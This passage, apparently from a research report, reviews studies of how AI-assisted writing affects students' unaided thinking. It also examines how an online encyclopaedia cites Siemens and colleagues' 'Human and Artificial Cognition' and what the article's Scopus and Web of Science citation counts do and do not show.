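*Layer-sensitive cognitive offloading in generative AI-assisted writing* (Chen, 2026) comes closest to testing both parts of the hypothesis together. Over eight weeks, 168 Chinese undergraduates wrote argumentative essays in English. Two classes used no AI. Two could ask AI for feedback, questions and help with language, but not for whole paragraphs or complete arguments, and had to explain what they did with each suggestion. Another two could use AI for almost anything. Markers scored the essays from 1 to 5 without knowing which group each student was in.

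| Group | Essays during the course | Unaided essay in week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.57 | 3.66 |
| Limited AI | 3.83 | 3.88 |
| Open AI | 4.02 | 3.59 |

The students with open access wrote the best essays while they had the AI. After they lost it, their essays were the worst, though only slightly worse than those of students who had never used AI. The gap was larger in a separate score for the quality of thinking, where they scored 3.43 against 3.60. The students with limited AI had the clearest advantage, but Chen cannot say whether they benefited from the limits or from having to explain their choices. The study had only six classes, so differences between the classes could also explain some of the result.

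Chen also scored, from 1 to 5, how much of each kind of work students handed over to the AI. Each extra point for reasoning was associated with a drop of 0.34 points in the unaided thinking score, and each extra point for grammar and wording with a drop of 0.24. The larger drop for reasoning fits the hypothesis, but the drop for grammar and wording does not, because the hypothesis predicts no loss from handing those over. The two effects are hard to separate because students who left one kind of work to the AI tended to leave it the other kinds too.

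None of these studies shows that AI lowers people's general mental ability. *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change* (Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues, 2025) tested for such an effect in 30 adults who did puzzles and other exercises for four weeks, half of them with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group worked more efficiently, but the study found no difference between the groups in how their scores on standard tests of problem solving and verbal ability changed. With so few people, it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

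### Can metacognition take the place of practice?

Siemens hoped that education would do more to develop metacognition, and recent research gives him some support. In *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction*, Fan, Yan and colleagues (2026) distinguish handing over a task from also handing over the judgement about it. One student might ask an AI to summarise a long article and use the time saved to look for weaknesses in the article's argument. Another might have the AI plan an essay, find the evidence and then assess the draft. This student has stopped monitoring the work, and a polished result may lead them to overestimate their own ability. Fan and colleagues suggest that students decide what they want before they consult an AI, and afterwards try to explain the answer without it.

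Siemens and his colleagues did not test their theory in an experiment, but Chen's results are relevant to it. Heavy use of AI was less strongly linked to poor unaided thinking among students who were good at planning and checking their own writing. For these students, each extra point on Chen's five-point scale of offloading went with a thinking score 0.33 points lower, compared with 0.54 points lower for students who were worse at managing their work. The smaller drop is still about 60% of the larger one, so a university that taught metacognition as Siemens recommends would probably still have to make students practise building arguments on their own.

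## How the article has been cited

Volunteer editors of an online encyclopaedia cite "Human and Artificial Cognition" in two footnotes to their article on cognition. This is the only citing work confirmed for this report. Scholarly works have also cited the paper, but the available evidence gives only the total number of citations without listing the works, so it doesn't show what researchers use the paper for.

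### An encyclopaedia's use of the article

The first footnote supports the editors' definition of artificial cognition as the use of computers to emulate and model mental processes such as perception and reasoning, mainly in AI and robotics. The editors cite both the introduction of the article by Siemens and colleagues and a 2021 work by Taylor and Taylor, so the wording may come more from one than the other.

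This definition is an awkward fit with the functional view, because "emulate" suggests a machine that copies the way people think.

The second footnote cites only Siemens and his co-authors, at the end of a passage on how people and machines differ. The editors write that machines are very good at processing large amounts of data quickly, while people are usually better at judging emotional significance and at finding solutions that need new ideas. They give two examples of how the work can be divided. In aviation, automated systems monitor the flight and predict turbulence so that pilots can concentrate on decisions. In a self-driving car, the machine takes over navigation altogether.

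For this passage the editors cite four parts of the article: the introduction, section 2 (which has the same title as the article), section 3.1.2 on computer vision, and section 5 on human and artificial cognition in practice. The abstract assigns no particular tasks, but these headings suggest that the article discusses specific technologies and uses. Because a single footnote covers the whole passage, readers can't tell from it which statement comes from which section, or whether the examples of pilots and self-driving cars come from the article or the editors.

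The editors also write in the present tense, although their source is from 2022 and the Navier–Stokes proof has since made it harder to claim that only people have new ideas. They add that machines process data according to "predefined algorithms", a description that fits a payroll program better than software that has learned from past payments.

The editors use the article to define artificial cognition and to support dividing tasks between humans and AI. They say little about coordination, such as what a pilot should do when the turbulence forecast looks wrong. They also don't cite the article in their paragraph on education, even though Siemens and his co-authors wrote it for education researchers.

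### Citation counts

On 25 May 2026, George Siemens's staff profile at the University of Adelaide showed that "Human and Artificial Cognition" had 111 citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature. The paper by Markauskaite and colleagues in the same volume of the journal had 336. Siemens's most cited work on the profile, a 2013 article about learning analytics, had 990.

Other services may give different totals because each counts only the citations in the publications it covers. Scopus and Web of Science choose which journals and books to include. Google Scholar searches the web more widely and finds many theses and unpublished papers, so its totals are usually higher. Services also add new publications at different speeds and sometimes fail to match a badly written reference to the right work.

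Citation counts can differ widely between databases. On the University of Adelaide profile, a 2023 article on AI and complex problem-solving by Siemens and four others had 137 citations in Scopus and 88 in Web of Science. A 2014 handbook chapter by Baker and Siemens had 331 in Scopus and 458 in Web of Science.

The profile gives no Web of Science figure for "Human and Artificial Cognition", most likely because Web of Science covers the journal only from 2023, not because the paper has no citations there. Of the five papers on the list from the same journal, only the two from 2023 have a figure. The other three are from 2021 and 2022.

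Counts also go out of date quickly. A copy of the University of Adelaide profile from 6 February 2026 showed 309 citations for the paper by Markauskaite and colleagues, 27 fewer than in May. The figure of 111 has probably risen since then too.

### What the total leaves out

A citation of the article doesn't necessarily mean agreement with it. A paper that borrows its definition counts the same as one that cites it to argue that people and machines are not separate systems.

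Some of the 111 citations may come from the authors themselves. The profile lists 13 works by Siemens from 2023 to 2025, including ones with his co-authors on artificial creativity and on trust in algorithms, but doesn't show whether any of them cite the article. Even if all 13 did, they would make up only about 12% of the total, so most citations probably come from works Siemens did not write. His co-authors and other colleagues have also published without him, but the profile doesn't show how many of those works cite the article.

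It is also unclear from the citation total whether anyone has tested the article's proposals. A study could test them by, for example, giving several groups the same task, moving the handoff between person and AI to a different point for each group, and measuring the effect on what people learned or decided. Citing the article for the claim that people and machines have different strengths would not test them. The experiments by Xu and colleagues on when an AI should pass a question to a person are relevant to the proposals whether or not they cite the article.
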